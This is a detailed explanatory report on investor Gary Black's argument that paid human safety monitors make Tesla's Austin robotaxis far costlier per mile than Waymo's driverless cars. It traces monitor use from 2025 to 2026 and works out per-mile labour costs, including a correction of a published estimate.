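# Gary Black's argument that safety monitors break Tesla's robotaxi economics

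## What did Gary Black and James Stephenson disagree about?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Much of its commercial appeal is that the operator doesn't have to pay a driver. Tasha Keeney, an analyst at the fund manager ARK Investment Management, estimates that robotaxi fleets could eventually cut the cost of ride-hailing to around $0.25 a mile, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Won’t Be The Only One To Crack Unsupervised Autonomy*. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, already carries passengers in cars with no company worker inside. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car.

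In mid-2026, investors James Stephenson and Gary Black argued over safety monitors, the Tesla employees who ride in its robotaxis. Stephenson held that a car can drive itself even with a monitor in it. Black replied that the monitor makes the car much more expensive to run.

### The two men and the exchange

Gary Black is managing partner of The Future Fund, an American investment firm, and has long commented on Tesla on the social network X. Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Tesla's Robotaxi Valuation Ignores Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia Threat* describes him as a longtime Tesla "bull", an investor who expects the company to do well. He said there that Tesla's self-driving technology will "of course" work, but he doubted that Tesla would dominate the market once it did. Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Hopes Dashed By Uber, Lyft* reported in May 2025 that he expected Tesla to make no money from robotaxis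 for several years, since it still had to build a network of riders and take business from Uber and Lyft.

James Stephenson is a Tesla investor who posts about the company on X. Benzinga also called Black an investor in 2025. These descriptions don't include how many shares either man held, so how much each stood to gain or lose from Tesla's share price when they argued is unknown.

Stephenson claimed that a car is still autonomous if its safety driver never intervenes, presumably because the software does all of the driving and would have done the same with the seat empty. Black replied that a Tesla robotaxi with a paid monitor aboard would have "far higher" operating costs than rivals' cars with no paid staff inside.

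The exchange probably took place on June 30, 2026, or shortly before. Two Benzinga reports from that summer, dated June 30 and July 24, could have covered it. The July report, *Tesla Trailing Alphabet's Waymo on Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors, Says Gary Black* (2026), covers a different post, in which Black compared the sizes of the two companies' fleets. It mentions neither Stephenson nor the cost of running a car. The June date therefore rests on elimination, not direct confirmation.

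By the end of August, Black was having a similar argument with another Tesla supporter, Jo Bhakdi. He told Bhakdi that Wall Street's doubts were about Tesla's future market share, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026).

### What the terms mean

A safety monitor is a paid employee who rides in the car, watches the driving and can stop the car. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin with about ten Model Y SUVs, the monitors were Tesla employees in the front passenger seat, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. A safety driver is a monitor who sits behind the wheel and can take over the driving. Sherwood News reported that Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area has used safety drivers with the supervised version of the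 company's software.

People in this debate often use "safety driver" and "safety monitor" interchangeably. Black wrote in August 2025 that Tesla "still requires a safety driver in every robotaxi it operates", in a post that Gary Black Tracker (2025) reproduces, although the Austin workers were sitting on the passenger side. He used the same phrase that November, in a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Gary Black Pushes Back On Musk’s Autonomy Hype*. Stephenson's claim is also about a "safety driver". The worker's seat makes no difference to Black's argument, because Tesla pays for the worker's time either way, but it makes some difference to Stephenson's. Someone at the wheel can make many small steering corrections, while someone in the passenger seat has fewer ways to help the software, so a trip with no help from the passenger seat is slightly less impressive.

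An intervention is any act by a monitor, a safety driver or a worker outside the car that changes what the car does. Sitting alert and ready to press the button does not count. Fortune (2025) reported one intervention in July 2025, when a monitor stopped a robotaxi at a rail crossing. A single stop like this is enough to contradict Stephenson's "never."

Tesla calls rides with no company worker in the car "unsupervised." Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that the company used the term on its July 22, 2026 earnings call, when its AI chief gave the fleet's total unsupervised miles. If the June date for their argument is right, neither Black nor Stephenson had that figure at the time.

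Tesla's definition of "unsupervised" covers only what is inside the car. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the first Austin drives with no monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) reported that a black Tesla was following each car that observers had spotted without a monitor, and concluded that Tesla had moved the monitor into the car behind. That arrangement meets Tesla's definition but doesn't lower its costs, because the company still pays a worker for the hour and also runs a second car that carries no passengers.

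Unit economics means the revenue and cost of one ride, one mile or one car, before company-wide costs such as research. At launch, Tesla charged passengers a flat $4.20 a ride. If a monitor cost Tesla $25 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, the fare covered about ten minutes of the monitor's time. A ride that took longer, counting the drive to the pickup and the wait before it, would have lost money even before Tesla paid for electricity, cleaning or the car. Adding cars would not help, because each such ride would lose money in the same way.

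Black's "far higher" makes sense only if it refers to costs per unit. According to figures he shared in July 2026, Waymo ran about 3,500 vehicles and gave roughly 500,000 paid trips a week, while Tesla had an estimated 40 vehicles and 4,000 weekly rides. Waymo's total costs must be far larger than Tesla's, but that doesn't count against Waymo. Unit economics uses figures such as weekly trips per vehicle, which come to about 143 for Waymo and 100 for Tesla. Weekly costs, such as a parking space or a car loan, are lower per trip for the fleet whose cars make more trips.

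### Why both claims can be true

Stephenson's claim is about what the software can do, while Black's is about what the service costs. The two can both be true, because a safety monitor earns the same wage whether or not they ever have to intervene. Even if the car drives every trip unaided, the service still has to pay for the monitor.

A robotaxi could also fail Stephenson's test and still be cheap to run. A car with no employee inside might get confused by traffic cones several times a day and wait for a remote worker to tell it where to go. It would fail the test because someone keeps intervening, but the company would pay no onboard wage, and running costs might be low if one remote worker could look after many such cars. Similarly, a month of Austin rides without an intervention would be good evidence for Stephenson but wouldn't change Tesla's payroll for that month. At least on cost,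 then, Black's reply doesn't rebut Stephenson.

Black also disputed the label on other occasions. In March 2026, he said a robotaxi that arrives with a monitor is supervised "by definition", Finviz reported. But he could let Stephenson call every car in Austin "autonomous" and still argue that the cars cost too much to run.

The claims do bear on each other in one way. If monitors really never intervene, Tesla is paying them for nothing and has good reason to remove them, after which Black's argument no longer applies. But monitors who have not yet intervened may still be needed later. Serious accidents are rare per mile even for mediocre drivers, so a clean record over a modest distance is weak evidence that they won't be. Fortune made the related point that the safety of such a service depends on how many miles its cars cover before the first accident.

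On the July call, Musk said that safety limited the pace of the launch, and the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described working through problems with a "smaller fleet in a controlled manner", as Benzinga reported. Tesla can believe that its software hardly ever needs help and still not be ready to risk a passenger's life on it. As long as that is the case, Stephenson may be right about the driving while Tesla keeps paying the cost of the monitors that Black objects to.

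### What Black's argument needs

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. **Presence.** A paid monitor rides in the car.
2. **Cost.** The monitor adds a large sum to each mile.
3. **No offset.** Nothing else in Tesla's costs is low enough, compared with its rivals' costs, to make up for the monitor.

Together, these three premises imply that a mile in a Tesla robotaxi costs far more than a mile in a rival's car. Black did not need to spell out all three in a post on X, but the conclusion does not follow if any one of them is false.

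Black concludes that a Tesla robotaxi with a safety monitor costs far more per mile than a rival's car. For that to be true, the monitor must cost far more per mile than Tesla saves elsewhere. Those savings have to take account of staff outside the car, since a rival with nobody in the front seat may still have people watching from an office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Tesla without its monitor ran 30 cents a mile cheaper than a Waymo. A monitor at 30 cents a mile would make the two companies' costs equal, and one at 40 cents would make Tesla's slightly higher. Tesla's cost would be "far higher" only if the monitor cost much more than 30 cents a mile.

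The cost premise looks like the safest of the three, though it requires converting an hourly cost into a cost per mile. Tesla pays monitors by the hour, so M is a monitor's hourly cost divided by the miles the car covers in an hour. Slow traffic raises M, as does waiting between rides, when the car earns nothing but the monitor is still paid. Tesla's Austin service opened with an 18-hour day, from 6 a.m. to midnight, and a car on the road for all of it would need more than two eight-hour shifts of monitors. Most of a ride-hailing company's other costs fall per mile as it grows, but this one does not as long as each car has its own monitor, because the number of monitors rises in step with the number of cars.

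"No offset" is the premise most open to challenge, and a comparison of cars with and without a hired person leaves it out. Tesla builds its own vehicles and fits them with cameras, while Waymo buys vehicles from other manufacturers and adds lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and radar. If that makes R − T large, Tesla could come out close to its rivals even with an expensive monitor. In the same series of remarks in March 2026, Black called Waymo's move to cheaper vehicles a "key part" of its push to grow profitably. If he is right, R is falling, which leaves Tesla less room to absorb the cost of a monitor.

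The remaining factor is presence, which is a matter of proportion because a fleet can have monitors in only some of its cars. Stocktwits reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI software chief, said some vehicles would keep their monitors for now while the company gradually expanded its unsupervised rides. If s is the share of miles driven with a monitor aboard, the average cost of a mile is T + sM. Black's argument applies in full when every mile has a monitor. If only a tenth of the miles do, monitors add a tenth as much to the average cost, although each car that still has one remains as expensive as before. The calculation should also include workers in following cars, even though Tesla would count those rides as unsupervised.

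## Did Tesla's Austin robotaxis still carry safety monitors?

Black's first premise is that a paid monitor rides in the car. Every Tesla robotaxi in Austin had one in June 2025, but apparently none did by the autumn of 2026. Black and Stephenson argued between those dates, when Tesla was running cars with and without monitors in the city and publishing very little about how many of each it had.

### The first rides without a monitor

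Tesla launched with about a dozen cars, all with monitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That autumn, Musk promised several times that the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. In December Tesla started testing cars with nobody inside, but paying passengers still rode with a monitor.

The first public rides without a safety monitor began on January 22, 2026, seven months after the launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Elluswamy described "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in" with cars that still had monitors. The whole fleet was small. Ethan McKanna, a Texas A&M engineering student who reverse-engineered Tesla's robotaxi app to see which cars were available, had found 32 different Model Ys, usually with fewer than ten running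 at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*.

Monitors in black Teslas followed even these few cars, and Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, cited a passenger's video as evidence that more than one car could follow a robotaxi. Hurd expected the arrangement to last as long as the software needed human help. By September, Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* described the trailing cars as a past stage, since replaced by occasional remote control. It is unclear when Tesla stopped using the last of them.

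The monitor-free rides reportedly paused soon after the January announcement, so that date marks the first such rides, not the start of a steady service.

Musk said that month that Tesla had about 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area combined. In February, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) put the Austin fleet at about 45, based on federal crash-reporting data. If both numbers are right, about nine in ten of those 500 vehicles were in the Bay Area, where every car had a human driver.

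### Dallas, Houston and a mixed Austin fleet

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston on April 18, 2026, with no monitor in the car. After nine days, observers had spotted only two cars in each city, according to Juurikas (2026) in *Robotaxi Report #4*.

Tesla was still running robotaxis both with and without supervisors in Austin. Juurikas described a couple whose robotaxi dropped them a quarter of a mile from their restaurant in 91-degree heat, with a Tesla supervisor in the front seat. The supervisor called support, which didn't help. Juurikas guessed that supervisors could step in only for safety, not to drive passengers to their destination. He also guessed that Tesla sent supervised cars when no unsupervised car was free.

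On June 3 Tesla announced that unsupervised robotaxis were available across the Austin metropolitan area, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026). The announcement described where a car without a monitor could go, so it doesn't establish how many of Tesla's robotaxis ran without one.

### How many cars were there in the summer of 2026?

Accounts of that summer range from every Austin car having a monitor to none having one, and fleet counts range from under 20 to 84. Much of the difference in fleet counts comes from people counting different things.

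The official numbers cover cars that Tesla had registered. A Texas rule that took effect on May 28 requires companies to disclose how many automated vehicles they operate commercially. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Tesla's first filing listed 42, compared with 577 for Waymo. By June 9 Tesla had 59 in three Texas cities, according to another Bloomberg reprint, Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). JPMorgan gave 84 for Tesla and 640 for Waymo in Texas. Both numbers are higher than those in the May filings, so the bank was probably using a later version of the same register.

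Other people counted the cars in use. McKanna runs Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies mainly on trip logs from riders' phones. In mid-June, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* used the site's data to count 31 Teslas seen on the road across all markets in the previous seven days, only 14 of them running without a monitor or driver. Reports that the fleet had shrunk to about 20 cars seem to rest on similar counts. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, for instance, mentioned a fall in Austin from about 25 cars in the spring to around 17.

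The figure of about 30 driverless cars comes from Basenor's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up*, a post on a vendor's blog, and the figure of about 40 comes from Black.

| When in 2026 | Teslas | What the number covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | Robotaxis registered in Texas | Tesla, in a state filing (Insurance Journal) |
| Early June | about 50 | Cars in operation in Austin | City officials (IT之家) |
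| Early June | about 30 | Model Ys running without monitors | Basenor, original source unclear |
| June 9 | 59 | Whole fleet in three Texas cities | Bloomberg (Insurance Journal) |
| Mid-June | 31 | Cars seen working in one week, all markets | Robotaxi Tracker (Electrek) |
| Mid-June | 16 | The same, Austin only | Robotaxi Tracker (Electrek) |
| Mid-June | 14 | Cars seen working without a monitor, all markets | Robotaxi Tracker (Electrek) |
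| Mid-2026 | 84 | Robotaxis in Texas | JPMorgan |
| Late July | about 40 | Tesla's fleet in a comparison of cars without onboard staff | Black (Benzinga) |
| Mid-August | 54 | Cars that gave rides without a monitor in Austin over two weeks | Robotaxi Tracker (The Next Web) |

Most of these numbers are consistent with each other. Tesla could have had 59 cars on the Texas register in June and sent out fewer than half of them in a given week.

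### Did most Austin cars have a monitor in June?

By a rough estimate from mid-June tracker data, 12 of the 16 active cars in Austin still carried safety monitors. Of the 31 active cars in the data, 17 had a worker aboard. Five of those were Bay Area cars with drivers, which leaves 12 in Texas. All 12 were in Austin if the seven active cars in Dallas and the three in Houston were still running without monitors, as they had at launch.

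But Tesla's mileage shows that the tracker missed some cars. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that Tesla's paid robotaxi miles rose from about 1.7 million in its first-quarter report to about 2.4 million at the end of June. Spread over 31 cars, those 700,000 miles in 13 weeks come to about 250 miles per car per day. At the 15 mph assumed for the illustrative car, each Tesla would have needed a paying passenger aboard for more than 16 hours a day. That isn't believable for a service whose customers in Austin often waited over half an hour.

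Many of the missing cars were probably in the Bay Area. Juurikas said in April that about 200 cars had been confirmed active there at some points, and it seems unlikely that the true number had dropped to five by June. But the tracker was also missing unsupervised cars. McKanna said in August that some of its figures had lagged and that he had found more cars running without monitors than the site had shown. The three-quarters estimate for Austin may therefore be too high.

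Tesla's mileage provides a check, independent of the tracker, on the share of rides with a monitor. By the end of September, Tesla had driven about 2 million miles unsupervised. That was roughly eight times the total a quarter earlier, according to the Tencent reporter 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, which puts the total at the end of June at about 250,000 miles. Even if Tesla drove all of those between April and June, at least 450,000 of that quarter's 700,000 paid miles, or 64%, had a worker in the car. These figures cover the Bay Area as well as Texas, so they can't settle the question for Austin alone. Across Tesla's whole service, though, Black's premise still described most of the miles when he argued with Stephenson.

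Tesla may have kept monitors in some Austin cars until about the start of August. McKanna said in the second half of August that supervised rides there had stopped "for a couple weeks", and he was finding cars he had earlier marked as supervised now giving rides without a monitor. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) relayed a conflicting claim by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt, who posted on June 22, the first anniversary of the launch, that the Austin fleet was now unsupervised. Tesla could have removed the last monitors in the week after Electrek's count, but if McKanna is right, Merritt's post was more than a month early.

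### What Tesla and Black reported in July

On its July 22 earnings call, Tesla gave its first running total of unsupervised miles, which was 380,000 across six cities in Texas and Florida. Paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in the service overall, according to *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. About 15% of the miles since launch therefore had no monitor. This average understates the share in July because it includes the seven months when every public ride had a monitor.

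In Florida, Tesla opened in Miami on July 3 and announced Orlando and Tampa the day before the call, all without monitors. The service areas in Miami and Houston were limited to quieter districts away from the center, and Reuters reporters who tried the newly launched Texas services faced long waits and sometimes could not get a car. On the call, the Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked why Tesla still had vehicles "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Elluswamy replied that Tesla could get a lot of miles out of a few cars.

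After the call, Black posted a fleet comparison in which Waymo had about 88 times as many cars as Tesla's estimated 40, and 125 times as many weekly rides. Benzinga presented the fleet figures as counts of vehicles without onboard safety staff. If Black meant that, he accepted about three weeks after his reply to Stephenson that some 40 Teslas ran without safety staff on board. He may instead have been counting Tesla's whole active fleet outside the Bay Area. In the same remarks he repeated that driving with a monitor in the car is supervised driving, and he would have had little reason to stress this if he thought all the monitors were gone.

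His estimate of 40 cars soon went out of date. On September 3 Elluswamy announced that Tesla had reached 1 million unsupervised miles, 620,000 of them in six weeks. To cover that distance, 40 cars would each have had to drive about 360 miles a day. At 15 mph, that would take 24 hours a day and leave no time to charge, so Tesla must have been running many more than 40 cars by then.

### How Austin lost its monitors in August

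The tracker provides the best evidence that the Austin cars no longer carried monitors. McKanna told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides the tracker had logged over two weeks, in 54 different cars, ran without a monitor. About 30 more Teslas were running without monitors in Dallas and Houston.

A week earlier, the tracker had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars in six markets, but part of the jump comes from McKanna's corrections to its sources. The Next Web pointed out that he had also spent the summer as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team, which is a reason for caution, though riders posting on Reddit and X described the same change.

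The 170 rides without a monitor make it unlikely that many of Tesla's Austin cars still carried one. If even 2% of Austin rides had carried a monitor, a random sample of 170 would have had only about a 3% chance of including none. This sample wasn't random, because it came mostly from people who had chosen to install a tracking app, who may take more rides than most at the times and places where unsupervised cars are common. In September, Electrek, usually a harsh critic of the program, wrote that basically all of Tesla's miles outside the Bay Area were now unsupervised.

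Basenor disagreed that month, writing that most of the Model Ys on Tesla's register carried monitors, but the tracker's evidence is better. Registered cars may be parked, so the register is weak evidence about the cars that pick people up. The blog had also reported in June that the Austin fleet was fully unsupervised, which contradicts its later account unless Tesla put monitors back.

### The Cybercab

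The next cars to join the fleet, Tesla's two-seat Cybercabs, had no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. Tesla was testing the Cybercab on public roads in Austin by July 1, according to Curry's *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (2026). Employees rode first, and on September 3 Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the city's streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026) reported that Elluswamy said anyone could take a ride.

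Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) slightly overstated the case when it argued that without those controls the car "couldn't have human supervision". Tesla could put an employee with a stop button in one of the two seats, much as it did in the Model Y, but the employee would take up half the seats. A Cybercab with a monitor would make very little business sense, so Tesla has a strong reason never to run one with paying passengers.

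Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs for Austin at the launch. On October 9, Juurikas's EVwire reported a record 150 in Texas, 43% of Tesla's robotaxi fleet there. If 150 was the total, Tesla had about 350 robotaxis registered in Texas, roughly six times as many as in early June. Federal approval was less certain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, had sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, with answers due by October 30. If the regulator objects, Tesla can't resolve the objection by putting a driver behind the wheel.

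### The October week in Austin

In the week ending October 18, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard, up 30% from the week before. Waymo had averaged about 406,000 a week in the city. Musk said the battle for Austin "was never a real contest" in reply to an X user who suggested it might be over.

Lambert (2026) explained in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the two numbers cover different periods. Tesla's is from its latest and best week, while Waymo's is an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo's Austin fleet has grown since then, with city officials counting more than 250 vehicles around the start of June and Engadget reporting more than 300 in August. If Waymo's mileage grew in proportion to its fleet, it was driving nearly 490,000 miles a week in Austin by the end of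 the summer, and Tesla had not yet passed it.

Nationally, Waymo was clearly ahead. It averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter, about seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did in all its unsupervised markets combined. Waymo's total since 2020 was 271.3 million miles.

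Tesla's own mileage matters more to Black's premise than the race does. An illustrative car, in service 16 hours a day at 15 mph, covers 1,680 miles a week, so driving 438,000 miles in a week would take about 260 such cars. That is plausible for a company with some 350 robotaxis registered in Texas. By October, then, driving without a monitor had gone from a limited demonstration to the normal way Tesla's Austin service ran.

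### Where the premise held

Every public robotaxi ride in Austin had a safety monitor in the car from June 2025 until January 22, 2026. From then until about the start of August, only some cars had one. The mid-June count suggests that cars with monitors were the majority when Black replied to Stephenson, possibly by three to one. At least early in the year, some of the cars without a monitor on board were followed by a car carrying one. Since August, Black's premise that the cars need monitors on board has probably been false in Austin for both Model Ys and Cybercabs.

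Tesla's public robotaxi service in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa has never used safety monitors. Few cars ran in those cities when the two men argued, so they made little difference to Tesla's average cost.

The Bay Area is the large exception. Tesla's cars there have a safety driver at the wheel, under a California permit for ordinary chartered passenger transport. EVXL reported that, as of February, Tesla hadn't applied for the state permits it would need to test or run cars without a safety driver. In September, Electrek still described the service as Tesla employees driving Model Ys, with the company's software switched on part of the time. Juurikas was surprised in April at how many workers this took, and called maintaining such a workforce "very unsustainable".

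## How much does a safety monitor add to the cost of a mile?

A safety monitor who costs Tesla $25 an hour adds about $1.67 to each mile if the car averages 15 mph. Both numbers are assumptions, and what is known about pay and driving speeds suggests that the true cost in Austin was higher. The formula is:

monitor cost per mile = hourly employment cost ÷ average speed over the whole shift

Employment cost is everything Tesla spends on an hour of the monitor's work, including payroll taxes and benefits. Average speed is the distance the car drives in a shift divided by the hours Tesla pays for. Those hours include time spent at red lights, charging, and parked waiting for a request, so a car that cruises at 35 mph may average less than half that.

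The illustrative car is in service 16 hours a day, every day of the year. Over the year it drives 87,600 miles in 5,840 hours, and its monitors cost $146,000. The length of the service day doesn't affect the cost per mile, because miles and monitoring hours change in proportion to it.

### Why one car needs about three workers

A car that runs 16 hours a day needs two daily shifts, or 14 a week. A full-time employee works five shifts a week, so each car needs 2.8 employees. Dividing the car's 5,840 annual service hours by the 2,080 paid hours in a full-time job gives the same result.

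In practice the number is higher, because monitors don't spend all their paid hours in the car. Tesla's January 2026 advertisement for monitors in Austin, *AI Safety Operator* (2026), lists shifts of eight and a half hours, with six to eight hours of operating the car. The rest goes to safety checks, reports and presumably a meal break. If a monitor spends seven of eight paid hours in the car and takes an ordinary amount of paid leave, each car needs about three and a half employees.

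This also lowers the speed in the formula. A car that averages 15 mph for seven hours covers 105 miles, but if Tesla pays the monitor for eight hours, the average over the paid shift is about 13 mph. The monitor then costs $1.90 a mile instead of $1.67.

### What Tesla pays its monitors

Tesla's Austin advertisements don't give a wage, so we estimate it from similar jobs. Tesla advertised the same position in Aurora, Colorado, in March 2026 at $22.73 to $24.84 an hour for the lowest grade and up to $43.20 for the highest. Avride, a competitor, advertises a *Safety Driver* job in Austin at $52,000 a year, or $25 an hour for a 40-hour week. Transportation and material-moving workers in the Austin area earned an average of $21.90 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Austin-Round Rock-San Marcos* (2026). An Austin monitor probably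 earned between $22 and $25 an hour.

The advertisements describe someone who drives the car, and Tesla may have paid monitors in the passenger seat on a different scale. But the Austin job included looking after ride-hailing passengers and intervening when the software needed help, so it is at least a close match for the monitors' job.

Benefits add a lot to the wage. In March 2026, private employers spent an average of $24.66 an hour on wages for transportation and material-moving workers and another $11.15 on benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The benefits figure includes $2.97 for legally required items such as Social Security, $3.38 for insurance and $2.09 for paid leave. It also includes overtime and shift premiums. Tesla was offering Austin operators 10% to 15% extra for afternoon and night shifts in mid-2026, and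 half of a 16-hour day falls in those shifts.

Altogether, employers spent about 45% on top of wages. At that rate, a monitor paid $22 to $25 an hour costs Tesla $32 to $36 an hour. Tesla's ratio could be different, but it advertises medical plans, paid holidays and a 401(k) retirement plan with employer contributions for full-time operators, so there is no obvious reason to expect a much lower one.

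Part-time workers would be cheaper, and Tesla advertised for some in Austin. Benefits make up 20% of the cost of a part-time private-sector worker, compared with 31.5% for a full-time one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). At that ratio, a part-time monitor paid $22 an hour would cost $27.50 an hour.

The assumed $25 an hour is low. With average benefits, it would leave a wage of about $17.20, less than the $18.25 US median in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. It would be about right for someone earning $22 an hour whose employer paid only the legally required benefits.

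Training adds much less than the monitor's wage. New taxi drivers usually get one day to two weeks of training. Two weeks at $25 an hour comes to $2,000, or about 6 cents a mile if the monitor then stays for a year. Tesla may train its monitors for longer than a taxi company would, and the cost per mile doubles if they leave after six months, but it would still be small compared with the wage.

The formula leaves out what Tesla spent on workers before it had any passengers. The Information reported in July 2026 that the company recruited hundreds of people to test and monitor the system before the Austin launch. A dozen cars running 18 hours a day would have needed only about 38 full-time monitors, so most of the recruits were probably testing.

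Wages are higher in the Bay Area, where Tesla still uses safety drivers. Tesla offered $25.25 to $30.60 an hour in Fremont in January 2026, and it advertised up to $34 in San Francisco. With average benefits, these workers would cost about $37 to $49 an hour, or $2.44 to $3.29 a mile at 15 mph.

### How fast does a robotaxi really go?

The 15 mph figure is harder to check than the wage, because neither Tesla nor Waymo seems to publish an average speed for a whole shift. A rough estimate for Waymo is possible from *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), which analyzes the monthly totals that Waymo reports to California's utilities regulator. By the end of 2025, a Waymo car was driving about 2.8 miles without a passenger for each trip. These empty miles were about 44% of the total, so the average passenger ride was roughly 3.6 miles. The gap between trips was about 18 minutes.

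Suppose the car averages 20 mph with a passenger aboard. The ride then takes 11 minutes, and the car covers 6.4 miles in a 29-minute cycle, an average of about 13 mph. To average 15 mph over the whole cycle, it would have to average 28 mph during the ride. That is fast for city streets, although some of these trips used freeways.

Tesla's cars probably averaged even fewer miles an hour, because they were less busy. The fleet figures that Black shared in July come to about 14 rides per car per day. The online publication Live in the Future assumes that each car averages 15 mph over a 16-hour day, giving 24 rides and driving 10 miles for each, including empty miles. A car that gave 14 such rides in 16 hours would average about 9 mph, and its monitor would cost about $2.80 a mile at $25 an hour. This is a rough estimate, because the 40 cars in Black's figures may not have had monitors and Tesla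 may have run them for fewer hours.

The table shows the monitor's cost per mile at different speeds and hourly costs. The $34 row uses the middle of the Austin estimate with full benefits.

| Employment cost per hour | 10 mph | 13 mph | 15 mph | 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $1.54 | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| $25 (assumed) | $2.50 | $1.92 | $1.67 | $1.25 |
| $34 | $3.40 | $2.62 | $2.27 | $1.70 |
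| $40 | $4.00 | $3.08 | $2.67 | $2.00 |

A drop in speed raises the monitor's cost per mile by more than an equal increase lowers it. At $25 an hour, slowing from 15 to 10 mph adds 83 cents a mile, while speeding up from 15 to 20 mph saves 42 cents.

### The cost of a paid mile

Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, but Tesla also pays the monitor during the drive to the pickup. The cost to compare with a fare is therefore the monitor's cost per mile divided by the paid-mile share, the fraction of all miles driven with a paying passenger aboard. If the share is 60%, the illustrative car drives nine paid miles an hour, and the monitor costs $2.78 per paid mile.

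Waymo's measured share is a little lower. Passengers were aboard for 53.6% of the 86 million miles in Abdelhalim's data, which cover nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The share was 36% in the first month of commercial service, rose as the service grew, and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Earlier research that Abdelhalim cites found that Uber and Lyft drivers also drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so a share just under 60% may be normal for ride-hailing.

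| Paid-mile share | Where the figure comes from | Monitor's cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Assumed | $2.78 |
| 56% | Waymo in California since mid-2025 | $2.98 |
| 53.6% | Waymo in California, whole period | $3.11 |
| 36% | Waymo in California, first month | $4.63 |

All four rows use the illustrative $1.67. No similar measurement seems to exist for Tesla's cars in Texas. Tesla's fleet there was small and new when Black made his argument, more like Waymo's in its early months than in recent ones, so Tesla's share could well have been under 50%.

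Waiting costs money too. At $25 an hour, an 18-minute gap between trips uses up $7.50 of a monitor's time.

### A published estimate of $0.46

Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* compares the running costs of Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and its figures imply a much lower cost for the monitor. It puts a Tesla at $0.28 a mile without a monitor and $0.74 with one, a difference of $0.46. It puts a Waymo at $0.64 a mile.

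The $0.46 is a mistake. Live in the Future divided one $40,000 salary by the 87,600 miles that the car drives in a year. But one of the article's assumptions is that every car has a monitor during all operating hours, which add up to 5,840 a year, and one full-time worker covers only about 2,080. To cover them all on a single salary, one person would have to work 16 hours a day, every day of the year, for $6.85 an hour, below the federal minimum wage.

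The corrected calculation still uses the article's salary of $40,000 a year, or $19.23 an hour. At 15 mph, that adds $1.28 a mile and brings Tesla's total with a monitor to $1.56 a mile.

| Version | Monitor per hour | Monitor per mile | Tesla's total per mile | Compared with Waymo's $0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $6.85 | $0.46 | $0.74 | 1.2 times |
| Corrected, same salary | $19.23 | $1.28 | $1.56 | 2.4 times |
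| Illustrative monitor | $25 | $1.67 | $1.95 | 3.0 times |
| Austin estimate with benefits | $34 | $2.27 | $2.55 | 4.0 times |

The published estimate contradicts Black. It has a Tesla with a monitor costing 16% more to run than a Waymo, which is "slightly higher" and well within the error of such figures. After the correction, the Tesla costs almost two and a half times as much, which is fairly described as "far higher".

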